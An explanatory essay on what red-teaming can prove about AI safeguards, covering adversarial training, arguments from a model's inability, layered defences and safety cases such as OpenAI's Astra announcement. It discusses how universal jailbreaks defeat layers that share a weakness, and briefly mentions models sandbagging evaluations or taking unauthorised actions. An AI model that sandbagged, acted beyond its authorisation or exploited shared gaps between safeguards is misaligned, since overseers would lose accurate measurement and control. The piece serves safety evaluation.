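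Ziegler's explanation shows why it matters what testers look for. The contractors were told to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. So they wrote borderline cases, such as an indirect reference to someone's throat having been slit the day before, and the classifier never trained on blatant ones. Many contractors also found a simple trick and kept using it. Ziegler suspects much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of these particular attacks. The same thing seems to have happened later with Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents.

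The team didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training can't work. They had used small models that couldn't learn all of the attack examples, and had updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool. They recommended updating it much more often and asking contractors for the worst failures they could find. Even if that had worked, the evidence would have been that attackers stopped finding failures, which is another null result.

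### When a model can't do the harm

A model that can't carry out an attack even with all its safeguards removed doesn't need an unbreakable safeguard against that attack, because no jailbreak can bring out an ability the model doesn't have. This inability supports a worst-case claim about every possible prompt, and it is probably the most convincing support available for a weak enough model.

The claim still depends on capability evaluations, but these are easier than red-teaming because testers don't have to get past any safeguards and usually know whether the model has succeeded. Testers can still underestimate the model if they use it badly or it sandbags. They also need to make enough attempts. If a model fails at a complete cyberattack 20 times in a row, its chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 14 per cent, and an attacker can keep trying. Attackers may also supply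 whatever the model lacks, for example by doing the hardest step themselves or getting another model to help with it.

The argument weakens as models improve. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it could rely partly on this argument, because Sol had failed to complete attacks on well-protected targets by itself. Less than eight weeks later, OpenAI reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a web page. For harms of that kind, the company could no longer argue that the model wasn't capable enough, and had to rely on its safeguards.

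### Several layers

According to OpenAI, severe harm "requires a chain of successful steps", so the company can put obstacles in several places without needing any one to be perfect. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards include trained refusals, checks across conversations, and classifiers that monitor its internal activity as it writes. Some conversations are also scanned by a system that can block an answer in real time. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive abilities for trusted users.

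Suppose a system has three layers, each of which misses 1 per cent of attacks. If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that get past all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. But the layers may share a weakness. A request disguised as a story might fool a refusal-trained model, a classifier and a monitor alike, especially if the company trained them on similar examples. If an attack that beats one layer has an even chance of beating each of the others, the share is

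0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025

or 2,500 in a million. The layers are individually as good as before, but together they let through 2,500 times as many attacks. An attacker who can keep trying would need about 400 attempts on average, compared with a million if the layers were independent. This makes account suspensions valuable, because they limit the number of attempts.

The same problem affects the chain of steps. If an attacker needs ten harmful answers and has a 50 per cent chance of getting each, independently of the others, the chance of getting all ten is about one in a thousand. With a universal jailbreak, the answers are not independent. A jailbreak that works on the first request will probably work on the other nine, so the chance of getting all ten could be close to 50 per cent.

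Multiplying the layers' miss rates also supports only an average-case claim. Each layer misses its own set of inputs, and the system is safe in the worst case only if no harmful input gets past all of them.

Red-teamers can measure how far the layers share weaknesses if the company lets them attack each one separately. For example, they could take 100 attacks that beat the first layer and try them on the second. If the second layer normally misses about 1% of attacks and the layers are independent, about one should get through, while 50 would suggest a serious shared weakness. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests of the refusals alone, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, though the company calls the results "directional rather than definitive". OpenAI also reports that Sol's cyber safeguards as a whole block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Most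 of that increase therefore probably came from the outer layers or stricter settings.

### Red-teaming in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. In a safety case for an AI model, a red-teaming result is evidence for one step, and the writer has to explain how that step supports the conclusion.

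Suppose a company wants to argue that a group of amateurs couldn't use its model to build a weapon. In its threat model, the company estimates that the group would need 30 days of help. Red-teamers take an average of 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and the company usually notices and blocks a jailbreak within seven days of its first use. The group would then need five jailbreaks in a row, which would take about 1,000 hours to find. If the company took a month to notice, the group would need only one jailbreak, which would take about 200 hours.

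The red-teamers' figure is the same in both cases, but the conclusion depends just as much on the company's response time, which needs other evidence, such as incident records or practice drills. A critic can also challenge each step separately, for example by arguing that the second jailbreak may be a small variation on the first and take two hours to find instead of 200. The company would then have to test how quickly red-teamers can get round a new patch.

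OpenAI's announcement about Astra on 1 September 2026 has many of the parts of a safety case, though the company didn't call it one. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and considered two ways it could be wrong. Malicious users might get Astra's help with a serious attack, or Astra might take harmful actions nobody had authorised. Against misuse, the company cited training, classifiers, stricter rules for suspicious accounts, limited access to the most advanced abilities and a team on call around the clock for new jailbreaks. Against unauthorised actions, it cited tests of Astra's behaviour and a monitor that can stop a task.

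Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the jailbreak tests, which supports one step of the argument about misuse. The classifiers have to catch the remaining 8.5 per cent, so the argument also depends on how often jailbreaks that get past Astra's refusals get past the classifiers too. The announcement doesn't give this figure. OpenAI published it two days before the release began, while a new round of red-teaming was still under way.

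Spelda and Stritecky argue that companies' safety claims have become acceptable because of the practices built around training and red-teaming, not because these tools can deliver the guarantees people want. A safety case could become another such practice if regulators only check that a company has written one. If the company publishes it, outsiders can at least question the steps in its argument that red-teamers using a chat window would never test, such as how long a patch takes.
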